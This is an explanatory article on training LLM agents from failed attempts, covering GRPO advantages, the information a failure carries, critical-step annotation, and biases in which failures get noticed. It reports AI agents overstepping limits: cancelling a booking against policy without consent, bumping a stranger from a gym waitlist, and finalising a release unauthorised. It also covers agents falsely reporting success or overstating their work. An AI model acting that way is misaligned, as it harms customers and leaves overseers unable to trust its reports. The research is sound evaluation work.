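# Training LLM agents on failed tasks with negative examples, expert flags and severity weights

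## What can an agent learn from a task it failed?

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task, such as writing software, searching the web or serving customers, by choosing actions, usually calls to software tools, and reading the results. Agents fail at many of the tasks they attempt. Developers can use the record of a failed attempt in training as a *negative example*, which is evidence of what not to do. A domain expert can add an *expert flag*, which marks the attempt as failed and ideally notes where, why and how badly. Developers can also give harmful failures more weight than trivial ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of all three ideas together on LLM agents, so the evidence comes from work on each idea separately, and much of it concerns mathematics problems rather than agents.

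### A booking that needed a correction

Suppose a customer bought a round trip three weeks ago, in ordinary economy and without travel insurance, and chose the wrong day for the flight home. She asks the airline's agent to move that flight from 25 to 26 May. The airline's rules in this example come from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, and the agent's tools are the benchmark's airline tools as listed in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026).

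| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls `get_reservation_details` | Round trip, economy, no insurance, three weeks old |
| 2 | Searches for flights on 26 May with origin and destination swapped | Flights in the wrong direction |
| 3 | Spots the swap and searches again | One direct flight with economy seats, $40 dearer |
| 4 | Describes the new flight and the extra $40, and asks for a yes | The customer agrees |
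| 5 | Reasons that a new date needs a new booking, and calls `cancel_reservation` | Confirmation of the cancellation; refund in 5 to 7 business days |
| 6 | Searches for the outbound flight, to book it again | Seats at twice the fare she originally paid |
| 7 | Asks the customer to pay the difference | She refuses and wants her old booking back |
| 8 | Calls `transfer_to_human_agents` | The conversation ends and she has no ticket |

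This is the attempt's *trajectory*, the full record of instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Each row is a *step*, which consists of one action and the reasoning that led to it.

The right call at step 5 was `update_reservation_flights`, which would have kept the outbound flight at its old price. The airline's policy permits cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, when the airline has cancelled the flight, for business-class tickets, or for a reason that the customer's insurance covers. None of these applied, but the software behind `cancel_reservation` does not check the rules, so the call went through. The policy also requires the agent to get explicit agreement to each action before changing a booking, and at step 4 the customer had agreed only to a new flight.

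Something close to this seems to have happened in August 2026. A Delta passenger asked the airline's AI assistant to cancel her outbound flight but keep her return, and it told her the return was still booked. According to View from the Wing's *Delta’s AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), the refund covered the whole trip, and Delta was charging nearly twice as much for a new one-way ticket.

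A developer with thousands of such records has to decide which failures to keep, who labels them and how much each one counts. Some training methods would discard the booking failure because they discard every failed attempt. If it is kept, the label could come from a *verifier*, an automatic check that compares the booking database with the expected result and rejects the attempt without giving a reason. A reservations specialist could point to step 5. The customer would leave an angry rating, which might be about the agent or the fares.

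The choice of labeller even affects what counts as a failure. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Closure Graph* that a correct final state does not establish that the user had authorised every change along the way. If the old fare had still been on sale, the agent might have cancelled, rebooked and ended with the right flights, and a check of the final itinerary alone could have passed it. Few airlines would want the failure to carry the same weight in training as a misquoted baggage fee.

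### How training uses an attempt

Training treats the model as a *policy*, a rule π that gives each possible next action a probability. *Supervised fine-tuning* makes the policy imitate examples. Take a task x and an example attempt that consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). Fine-tuning minimises

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

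and the sum shrinks as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability. In this form the method only imitates, so the developer has to feed it good attempts, such as one with the right call at step 5. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *NAT*, note that fine-tuning of agents typically uses positive examples only, and that successful trajectories are expensive to collect because even strong models succeed rather rarely.

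*Reinforcement learning* lets the policy make its own attempts and scores them. It maximises the average reward,

J = Σ r(x, y) · π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible attempts y. If r is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, J is simply the total probability of the successes minus the total probability of the failures, a split that Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) use in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Raising J means pushing successes up, much as fine-tuning does, and pushing failures down, which shifts their probability to other continuations that the model already found plausible.

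A raw reward gives no hint of whether a task was easy or hard. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which deals with this by comparing attempts at the same task. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, of about the same size as the policy, to predict how well an attempt should do. GRPO drops the second model and samples a group of attempts (64 per question in the original experiments). Each attempt's *advantage* is then

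Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size sets how hard the update pushes.

If the agent tries the booking correction eight times and succeeds twice, with reward 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. (Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages.) If the agent succeeds seven times out of eight, the one failure gets −2.65. With a success rate of p, a success gets √((1−p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1−p)), so the rarer outcome always moves the model more. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing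 by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts have the same outcome.

If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, calls this "advantage collapse" and lists the variance within groups among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero. The signal is missing partly because a pass/fail label hides differences between failed attempts. Five of the eight attempts might cancel the booking while three leave it untouched, and the verifier would still give all eight a zero. *SynAct* (2026) proves that when every attempt at a task fails, a score based on success cannot distinguish between the agent's choices, but a score based on end states can if different choices lead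 to different end states.

Basic GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt. When the agent loses the booking, training penalizes the correct step of looking up the reservation as much as the step of cancelling it.

In these formulas, the developer chooses whether to include failed attempts in the sum. The labeller supplies r. The developer can also multiply a failed attempt's term by a weight for how much that failure counts.

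### Why a failure usually carries less information

Suppose the agent faces K possible actions, all equally likely to be right as far as anyone knows, and exactly one of them is right. The uncertainty at the start is log₂ K bits. A success removes all of it and so provides log₂ K bits. A failure rules out one action and leaves K − 1, which provides

log₂ K − log₂(K − 1) = log₂(K/(K − 1))

bits. For K = 10 that is 3.32 bits from a success against 0.15 from a failure. The airline agent has 14 tools. If all 14 had been equally plausible at step 5, the news that `cancel_reservation` was wrong would have been worth 0.11 bits, while an expert who named the right tool would have supplied 3.81.

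An agent that never repeats a wrong action can find the right one among ten after nine failures, which together provide the same 3.32 bits. But a trained model may repeat wrong actions, and each failure can provide much less information when the task is long. Seven choices with ten options each make ten million sequences, and if only one of them worked, a single failure would provide roughly a ten-millionth of a bit. This is an extreme case, since most real tasks have many routes to success.

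Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* puts the matter in terms of the pass rate p. Someone who shows the model the right answer provides −log₂ p bits, which is a lot when p is small. A pass/fail verdict provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which never exceeds one and reaches one only at p = 0.5. Patel's illustration is a model that has to complete "The sky is" and learns only that "halcyon" was wrong, then that "serendipity" was wrong, through a vocabulary of some 100,000 tokens.

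That average has one term for success and one for failure, and their sizes swap as the agent improves. At p = 0.1, a success carries 3.32 bits and a failure 0.15, and at p = 0.9 these values are reversed. So an agent learns less from a failure than from a success only on tasks it usually fails. For an airline whose agent handles nine corrections in ten properly, the failed one is the most informative.

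Another objection to counting bits is that the count ignores what the bits are about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, points out that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains within as few as ten training steps, and that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well despite providing a signal on every token. The essay suggests that this is because a verdict on the task concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve, whereas most tokens in a good example have little to do with why it succeeded. It acknowledges that reinforcement learning only works for a model that already succeeds some of the time.

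Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, only on its own wrong answers. Its success rate on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7% with one try per problem, compared with 76.3% for GRPO, which used both right and wrong answers. This suggests that failed attempts contain substantial information a model can learn from. It does not establish that a booking agent would gain as much, because the experiment used math problems with a reliable verifier and no tools.

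### What failures offer that successes do not

Agents often fail hard tasks. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) ran three models from 2025 four times on each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench, and about half of the 600 runs failed. GPT-5, the best of the three, succeeded 60.0% of the time. A developer who kept only the successful runs would waste about half of the money spent on them all.

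Some of those failures had more to do with the benchmark than with the agents. Cao found seven tasks on which the airline's policy supports more than one reading but the benchmark accepts only one. GPT-5's score rises to 64.5% when these tasks are excluded. One disputed action is cancelling and rebooking, because the policy forbids changes to *basic* economy flights but does not address whether an agent may cancel such a ticket and book a new one. (This ambiguity does not excuse the agent in the example, whose customer has an ordinary economy ticket.) Training on failures mislabelled because of an ambiguous policy would teach the agent to avoid defensible actions.

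An agent's own failures also show the mistakes it actually makes, including those it will repeat. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) took two small models' wrong answers to mathematics problems and restarted the model 64 times from a point partway through each. Restarts just before a passage the model had written with high confidence reached the right answer 7.0% of the time for one model and 3.2% for the other. Restarts before uncertain passages in the same wrong answers succeeded about 16% of the time for both. This suggests that confident mistakes tend to recur, and a collection of successes would contain few examples of them.

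Other failures are too harmful for developers to wait for a second instance. Business Today reported in *AI assistant hacks gym booking system in first known Australian autonomous cyberattack* that a man in Melbourne asked his AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled the place of the stranger at the top of the list and could not restore it when the man asked. A developer can rerun such a task safely in a simulation, but in live use the record of the first failure may be the only example available.

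### How bad it was, and where it went wrong

*Severity* is how much harm a failure does, including whether anyone can undo it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by how far the harm could spread, whether it is reversible, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could have detected the problem beforehand. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative judgements without empirical validation. On these criteria, the lost booking affects one person, but none of the agent's tools can restore a cancelled reservation, no human approved the call, and the software did not block it.

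The *critical step* is where the failure originated. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step that contains a decisive error. An error is decisive if the attempt would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the rest of the attempt gone correctly, with all earlier steps unchanged. In the example, the critical step is step 5. The agent also made an error at step 2, where it swapped the airports, but it corrected that immediately. The problem became visible only at step 6, when the search returned the new fare.

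The severity of a failure and the location of its critical step can vary independently. If the outbound fare had not risen, the same mistake at the same step might only have made the customer wait for her refund. An agent that opened the wrong reservation at step 1 and then cancelled it could do just as much damage, but its critical step would be different. Severity is therefore a reason to change how much a whole attempt influences training, while the critical step indicates which part of the attempt should be penalized.

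Finding the critical step takes some work because a failed attempt can contain many errors. Qi and colleagues had annotators review 50 failed trajectories, and they found 381 errors, an average of 7.62 per trajectory. One error in each trajectory was critical, and the agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. Picking the first visible error is therefore a poor rule, but people have followed it. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a trajectory whose failure is attributed in an existing dataset to step 3, where the agent could not open some documents. The agent recovered from that and failed later for another reason.

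Qi and colleagues describe another failure in the same simulated airline as the lost booking. A customer with $200 to spend wanted her flights moved, and the agent moved them. At step 25 it then offered to upgrade only her outbound flight to business class, which the policy forbids because all flights in a reservation must share a cabin. The agent spent most of the remaining steps retrying payments for an upgrade that could not go through, and the attempt failed after 49 steps. The offer at step 25 is quite clearly the critical step, but unlike in the lost booking, the customer seems to have lost little except time, since she still had her corrected flights.

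## Where do records of failed attempts come from, and which failures go unrecorded?

Developers get records of failed attempts from benchmark runs that a test checks, conversations with simulated users, and logs of real use. An attempt is recorded as a failure only if something reveals that it failed. Tests can miss problems their writers didn't think to check for, and customers notice only the ones they run into. If the agent in the example had cancelled the booking and then told the customer that her flight home was now on 26 May, she might not have learned the truth until she got to the airport, and the conversation would have looked successful in the log.

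### Benchmark runs, simulated users and real logs

Benchmarks are the easiest source of failed attempts, because a developer can run the same tasks repeatedly and a program checks the result. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues collected runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Its tests check only the final state of the machine. The researchers combined seven models with three *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back), which should have produced 5,040 runs. But 1,197 of these ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure problems, and the researchers excluded them because they couldn't annotate incomplete records. To compare the systems fairly, they then narrowed the set to 89 tasks, which left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed. Some of the excluded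 runs had timed out, and an agent that uses up its time without making progress has arguably failed too.

The record of a benchmark run needs the full instructions as well as the actions. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model the opening part of a run and asked whether the run could no longer succeed. The model caught 18.2% of such runs when it knew only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also had the task's requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. The lost booking is a failure of this kind, because a call to `cancel_reservation` doesn't look wrong to a reader who hasn't seen the airline's policy.

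Tool outputs matter for a different reason. Without them, a success can look like a failure. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer with mouse, keyboard and command line. On one benchmark, GPT 5.5 had an official score of 45.1%, but it reached 85.0% when the judge read terminal output and tool responses as well as screenshots, because agents that prefer the command line leave few screenshots. The higher figure also counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded, so the extra tries explain some of the rise. Hu and colleagues also kept a snapshot of the starting state, which let them replay a failed run up to any step and hand the computer to another agent from there.

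Simulated users make requests, give or refuse consent, and react to the agent, which no one does in a command-line benchmark. In τ²-Bench, a second language model plays the customer. These customers are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The simulators gave more information up front, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. In Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and simulated customers exposed different failures from those human customers exposed. Records of failures with simulated users should therefore name the simulator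 and include its private instructions. Otherwise a developer cannot tell whether the agent misread the request or the simulator never made it properly.

Logs of real use usually come without a verifier, and few users leave a rating, so evidence of failure has to come from what users write and what they do next. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their coding agents. The logs contain prompts, replies, tool calls and their results. They also link each session to the code that the developer eventually saved, and mark which lines the agent wrote. That link is valuable because people often reject work without commenting on it. Developers deleted 29.8% of the code that agents produced, although some of it may have been good code they no longer wanted. An airline could similarly record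 the state of a booking for some days after the conversation, along with any later call to a human agent.

Even a detailed log of real use can leave the cause of a failure unclear. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. They could not determine the cause in 26.85% of these episodes, and in about half of those that involved faulty code. They propose saving snapshots of the project's state along with the conversation. Logs should also record the agent's permissions. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent had acted without authorisation, for example by finalising a release without confirmation.

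A log's format also limits which failures an analysis can detect. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) examined silently failed attempts to repair security flaws, looking for evidence in the turns after each repair went wrong. It flagged 29 of 32 cases from AG2, a framework that logs many turns, but none of 22 from the coding tool Aider, because each Aider log held a single message and so had no later turns to examine.

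### When failures begin and when they show

Even a developer with complete records of known failures needs to know how far back to look in each run. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked three steps: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered ("lock-in"), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the runs, the decisive error occurred by step 7, lock-in by about step 12, and the first visible sign by about step 16.

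For example, in one run the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it was committed to building the site in the wrong directory. Everything appeared to go well until step 23, when the version-control software reported that there was no repository there. Unchecked assumptions like this were the most common origin of failure, at 30.7% of runs.

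Agents often had little time to recover from the decisive error. In 39.1% of the failed runs, that error and lock-in came at the same step, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in is judged in hindsight. It means that the agent did not recover, though recovery may still have been possible. Only 18% of the runs stopped promptly after lock-in. In another 24%, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in. Much of the text in a failed record may therefore describe work that looks sensible but had little chance of saving the run.

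The annotators agreed closely. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 for the cause of the error and at least 0.94 for the three steps. However, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations for each run, and both annotators started from that draft and checked it against the record, so some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestions. In Tang and colleagues' study of real coding sessions, two people labelling causes chose identical labels only 65% of the time, though that is a different measure on different material.

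Hu and colleagues found an even longer delay. They joined short office tasks into long ones, so that the result of one task became an input to the next, and ran a reference solution to get the correct value at each stage. Six agents attempted the combined tasks and produced 619 failures for the test set. For each failure, software compared the run with the reference solution, and human annotators checked the result. They marked the root cause, which is essentially the critical step, and the first step where the error became explicit.

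The median gap between an error and the point where it became explicit was 17 steps. In one run, the user wanted his usual order from a salad chain. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3 but carried on, and the mistake surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. The error became explicit in 602 failures, and in 60.0% of those it first did so at the final step.

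The 17-step figure probably overstates the delay in ordinary office work, because the researchers designed these tasks so that an early mistake could affect much later steps. Its reliability is also uncertain, because Hu and colleagues don't report annotator agreement on the root-cause step or the first visible step. A second annotator labelled 30% of the runs from three of the six agents, and kappa for whether the agent had completed the task ranged from 0.77 to 0.88.

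Still, both studies suggest that where someone notices a failure is a poor guide to where it began. A developer who saved only the ten steps before the failure became visible would lose the root cause in more than half of the computer-use failures.

### When the agent reports success

Some failures don't show in the conversation because the agent says it has done the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success* and measures it in 9,876 public τ²-Bench runs from eight model families. The benchmark's verifier had rejected 1,730 of these runs. In 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent ended by claiming to have completed an action that had not happened, and the share was similar for retail tasks. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead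 of checking.

In the telecom tasks the rate was only 3%. The simulated customer in these tasks can operate the phone and see whether the fix worked, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks worked this way, and it also differs from the others in other respects.

Advani tested whether five language models, used as judges, could pick out false claims of success by reading the logs. The best setup had a 64% chance of rating a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple classifier trained on word patterns did much better. When it flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the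 best judge. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it did considerably worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for the same problem in real work, using the SWE-chat logs. They began with cases where a user challenged a claim in the agent's report and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of the resulting 395 claims, and in 69.3% of those the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the repository, so the requested change was not there.

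Cases that begin with a challenge cannot show how common unfaithful claims are, so Yang and colleagues also drew 500 sessions at random and obtained 435 usable work reports. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the log, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Not all of these reports described failed attempts, because an agent can do everything the user wanted and still misreport how many files it created.

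The researchers also had a language model label the emotion in 849 messages from the challenged cases and 849 random messages from other sessions, and they reviewed the labels. Users were dissatisfied in 40.28% of the messages from the challenged cases, against 17.90% in the comparison sample. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the study included a case only if the user had objected. Without those first objections the figure is 30.71%, still well above the comparison sample, though broken software may have annoyed these users as much as the inaccurate report did. More than half of the messages from the challenged cases were neutral in tone, so a developer who searched the logs for annoyed customers would miss many of them.

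Newer models seem to be better at this kind of checking than Advani's judges were. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of them. With instructions based on the patterns in the challenged cases, it found 86.98%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Such checking helps only when the log contains the relevant evidence, and the test left out claims that the researchers could not settle from the records.

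### The failures that were noticed

Most collections of failures from real use therefore consist of failures that somebody noticed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a single agent system in daily operation, where people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing that something looked off. Unit tests found almost none, but this is little evidence of how well the tests worked, because a bug they caught would never have become a silent failure and entered the collection.

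The distortion is easy to write down. If failures of type i make up a share fᵢ of all failures, and someone notices each with probability dᵢ, their share of the collection is

fᵢdᵢ / Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ

Suppose an airline's agent fails 100 times. In 60 cases it promises a refund and never issues it, and in 40 it loses a booking. If customers notice and report a quarter of the missing refunds and 95% of the lost bookings, the airline has records of 15 refund failures and 38 booking failures. Missing refunds then make up about 28% of the failures available for training, although they were 60% of all failures.

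Tang and colleagues say their data may undercount small coding errors, because developers complain when an agent breaks an explicit rule or does more than they asked, but may quietly fix a small error themselves. Broken rules appear in 38.33% of the episodes and faulty code in 17.82%, and the true proportions could be considerably closer. Yang and colleagues note that SWE-chat may also be missing whole sessions that developers abandoned and whose output they discarded. Baumann and colleagues estimated the possible effect of such gaps on their own data, where the average session has a success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 58.6.

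An unnoticed failure does further damage if the developer counts it as a success. Two of the eight attempts at the booking correction succeeded. If two of the six failures ended with a false claim of success that the developer believed, four attempts would appear to have succeeded. Under GRPO, each false success would then get an advantage of +1 instead of −0.58, so training would make it more likely. The advantage of each real success would drop from +1.73 to +1, and that of each of the four attempts still recorded as failures would drop from −0.58 to −1.

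The developer can correct for this by checking a random sample of all attempts against the final state. Comparing the sample with the complaints gives an estimate of each dᵢ, and the developer can then weight each noticed failure by 1/dᵢ. In the airline example, each reported missing refund would count four times, which restores the original 60. Weighting cannot restore kinds of failure that customers never notice. Those failures have to come from the random sample, which must be large if they are rare.

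## What do experts add when they flag a failure?

A verifier can only pass or fail the attempts in a random sample, while a human expert can also say where the agent went wrong, what it should have done and how much harm it did. There is fairly good evidence that training can use this detail, but a language model that had seen the right answers wrote the flags in the main experiment. Studies of human annotators have mostly measured how well the annotators agree and how long they take.

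### What a useful flag contains

A reservations specialist might flag the lost booking like this:

| Part of the flag | Entry for the lost booking |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Failed, and the customer lost both flights |
| Critical step | Step 5, the call to `cancel_reservation` |
| Cause | The agent assumed that a new date needs a new booking. The policy did not allow the cancellation and the customer had not agreed to it |
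| Severity | High: no tool restores a cancelled reservation, and the outbound flight now costs twice as much |
| What the agent should have done | Call `update_reservation_flights` with the new return flight and the old outbound one |
| Confidence | High for the step, medium for the severity, because airline staff might be able to reinstate the booking by hand |

Existing datasets contain most of these parts, but rarely all of them together. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four people with software debugging experience recorded 841 errors in 148 trajectories, giving each error a category, a location, evidence, a description and an impact rating of low, medium or high. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,243 failed attempts at web research, each with a written repair. It also marks a *tolerance span*, the shortest stretch of the trajectory in which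 any step would be an acceptable answer, which is useful when the exact step is arguable.

Severity needs its own definition. Deshpande and colleagues give a low rating to an agent that printed 20 characters of a file listing instead of all of it, and a high rating to an agent that printed a request instead of sending it. These ratings seem to measure damage to the task. An airline also cares about damage to the customer, so its specialists would need a scale that covers money, delay and whether anyone can reverse the action.

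Confidence ratings are rarer. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the annotator, itself a language model, rated its confidence as high for 38 failed runs, medium for 55 and low for 2. Such ratings help only if they predict something. A developer can check this by having a second person label some of the same attempts and seeing whether the two agree more often on the flags that the first person was sure about.

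### Does the explanation help training?

The correct action carries a lot of information because it identifies one tool among 14, but it is less obvious that an explanation adds anything. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench and on WebShop, a simulated online store. The "expert" is a language model, Gemma 4 31B, with privileged information. On the airline and retail tasks, it could read the benchmark's reference actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's private instructions.

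The expert model reviewed each step of another model's attempt at these tasks and marked whether the step was critical and whether it was a mistake. A step is critical if the score depends on it, so one trajectory can have several critical steps. For each mistake, the expert wrote one first-person sentence about what was wrong, then the word "Instead:" and the exact action to take. For the lost booking, that might be "I cancelled a reservation that the policy did not let me cancel", followed by "Instead:" and the call to `update_reservation_flights`.

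Researchers usually train on corrections by replacing the mistake with the right action and fine-tuning the model on the result. Zeng and colleagues instead left the mistake in the record and added a message saying that a coach had flagged it. They then fine-tuned the model to write the critique and the corrected action. The agent needs the coach only during training.

Training on critiques and corrected actions together beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of four models and two environments. The gains averaged 8.4 percentage points, or 5.6 without the largest, and ranged from 1.4 to 27.3. Critiques also beat corrections by an average of 5.0 points when each was the only training target for the flagged steps and the mistake stayed in the record. The training data also included steps that the expert model had approved, at a tenth of the weight. Leaving those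 out lowered one model's success rate on the customer-service tasks from 60.3% to 53.2%.

Much of the benefit depended on the expert model's privileged information. Without it, success on the airline and retail tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller models, and two of the three did worse than when trained on well-informed corrections without critiques. Shortening the expert model's detailed instructions mattered less, as long as the model could still see the answers.

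It is therefore hard to say how much a human specialist's critiques would help. A specialist knows the airline's policy but usually has no answer key, though she might notice when the key is wrong, as it arguably was on some of the ambiguous airline tasks that Cao found. The same Gemma model also played the customer and helped grade the attempts, so part of the gain may come from learning that model's habits. The method treats every accusation as true, so its results don't show how agents would react to false ones.

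*Trace2Skill* (2026) gives another reason to show the labeller more than the conversation. It compares two model analysts on the same 33 failures. One saw only the log, while the other could also open the files and check the submitted answer against the correct one. They agreed strongly on only 4 of the failures. When the log contained an error message about parsing, the analyst with only the log named it as the main cause 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the other. A specialist reviewing the lost booking should see the policy, the fares and the final state of the reservation.

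### How well do people agree on the critical step?

Flags are a poor basis for training if they depend on who wrote them. For TRAJDEBUG's benchmark, Qi and colleagues collected 400 failed trajectories from τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks, and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks. Three annotators labelled each trajectory. The marked step must contain an explicit mistake that can be shown from the available evidence, such as breaking an instruction or contradicting an earlier result. The mistake must also have caused the failure, which excludes errors that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome. If several steps qualify, annotators choose the earliest.

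In the lost booking, these rules exclude the swapped airports and step 7. At step 7 the agent asked the customer to pay the difference, but only because of the earlier cancellation.

Qi and colleagues measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which works much like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two annotators:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often annotators used each answer overall. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict. The correction matters most when one answer is very common. If annotators call 90% of attempts successful, two random verdicts match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a raw agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Critical steps are spread over many positions, so few match by chance and kappa stays close to the raw agreement.

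Kappa for the critical step was very high on τ²-Bench, at 0.91. On SWE-Bench Pro it was 0.674, but Qi and colleagues calculated it after dropping 24 of the 110 labelled trajectories because all three annotators had chosen different steps. On the remaining 86, 66.7% of pairs agreed. (Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so either the 0.674 or the 66.7% must be slightly off.) Including the dropped trajectories would lower raw agreement to about 52%, and kappa could be no higher than that. Dropping them gives cleaner labels, but it may also remove many of the failures that are hardest to explain.

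Even the τ²-Bench figure may overstate how well annotators agree on their own. They saw which database requirements the attempt had failed to meet, along with suggested answers from three language models. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the same step as the final label in 76.8% of cases. Some of the agreement could come from annotators accepting the same suggestion, as with Zhao and colleagues' annotators, who started from a model's draft. But written policies probably also raise agreement, because they settle many questions about what a customer-service agent should have done.

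The annotators agreed less about the kind of mistake than about its location. When they classified the critical step as conflicting with the task, with the earlier record or with itself, kappa was 0.41 on τ²-Bench and 0.38 on SWE-Bench Pro. This is a reason to ask experts to explain the cause in their own words, with evidence, as well as to choose from a list of categories. But written reasons can also be wrong. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found labels in TRAIL whose stated reasons contradicted the text they marked.

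Agreement is also lower when several agents share a task. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators working independently reached 0.64 on the decisive step, by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure with a similar scale. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts hired after interviews and trial tasks differed on which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that several answers can be valid. One expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code, so the two will blame different steps. These experts could mark as many steps as they liked, which gave them more room to differ than Qi and colleagues' annotators had.

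### What the reading costs

Expert flags take a lot of time. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, reviewed errors that language models had flagged in agents' work. Reviewing a trajectory took about 20 minutes on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, and about 30 minutes on DA-Code, a set of data analysis tasks. If an airline had 3,000 failed conversations a month, reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or roughly six full-time specialists. Finding errors without a model's suggestions would presumably take longer.

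The reviewers judged 1,131 flags:

| Reviewers' verdict | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right place, sound reasoning | 555 | 49% |
| Right place, poor reasoning | 289 | 26% |
| Should not have flagged | 287 | 25% |

The flags came from two open-weight models, and the results varied a lot with how the models were run. With little reasoning, 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags were false, compared with 16% with long reasoning. Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge was right about the location in about 88% of cases and about the reasoning in about 65%. The figures are slightly lower when each judge's flags are pooled from the published counts, with no judge above 87% for location or 60% for reasoning.

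These figures measure how many flags were right, not how many errors the judges missed, because the reviewers read only trajectories with at least one flag and did not look for further errors. An airline that copied this procedure would learn nothing about a promised refund that no judge had flagged.

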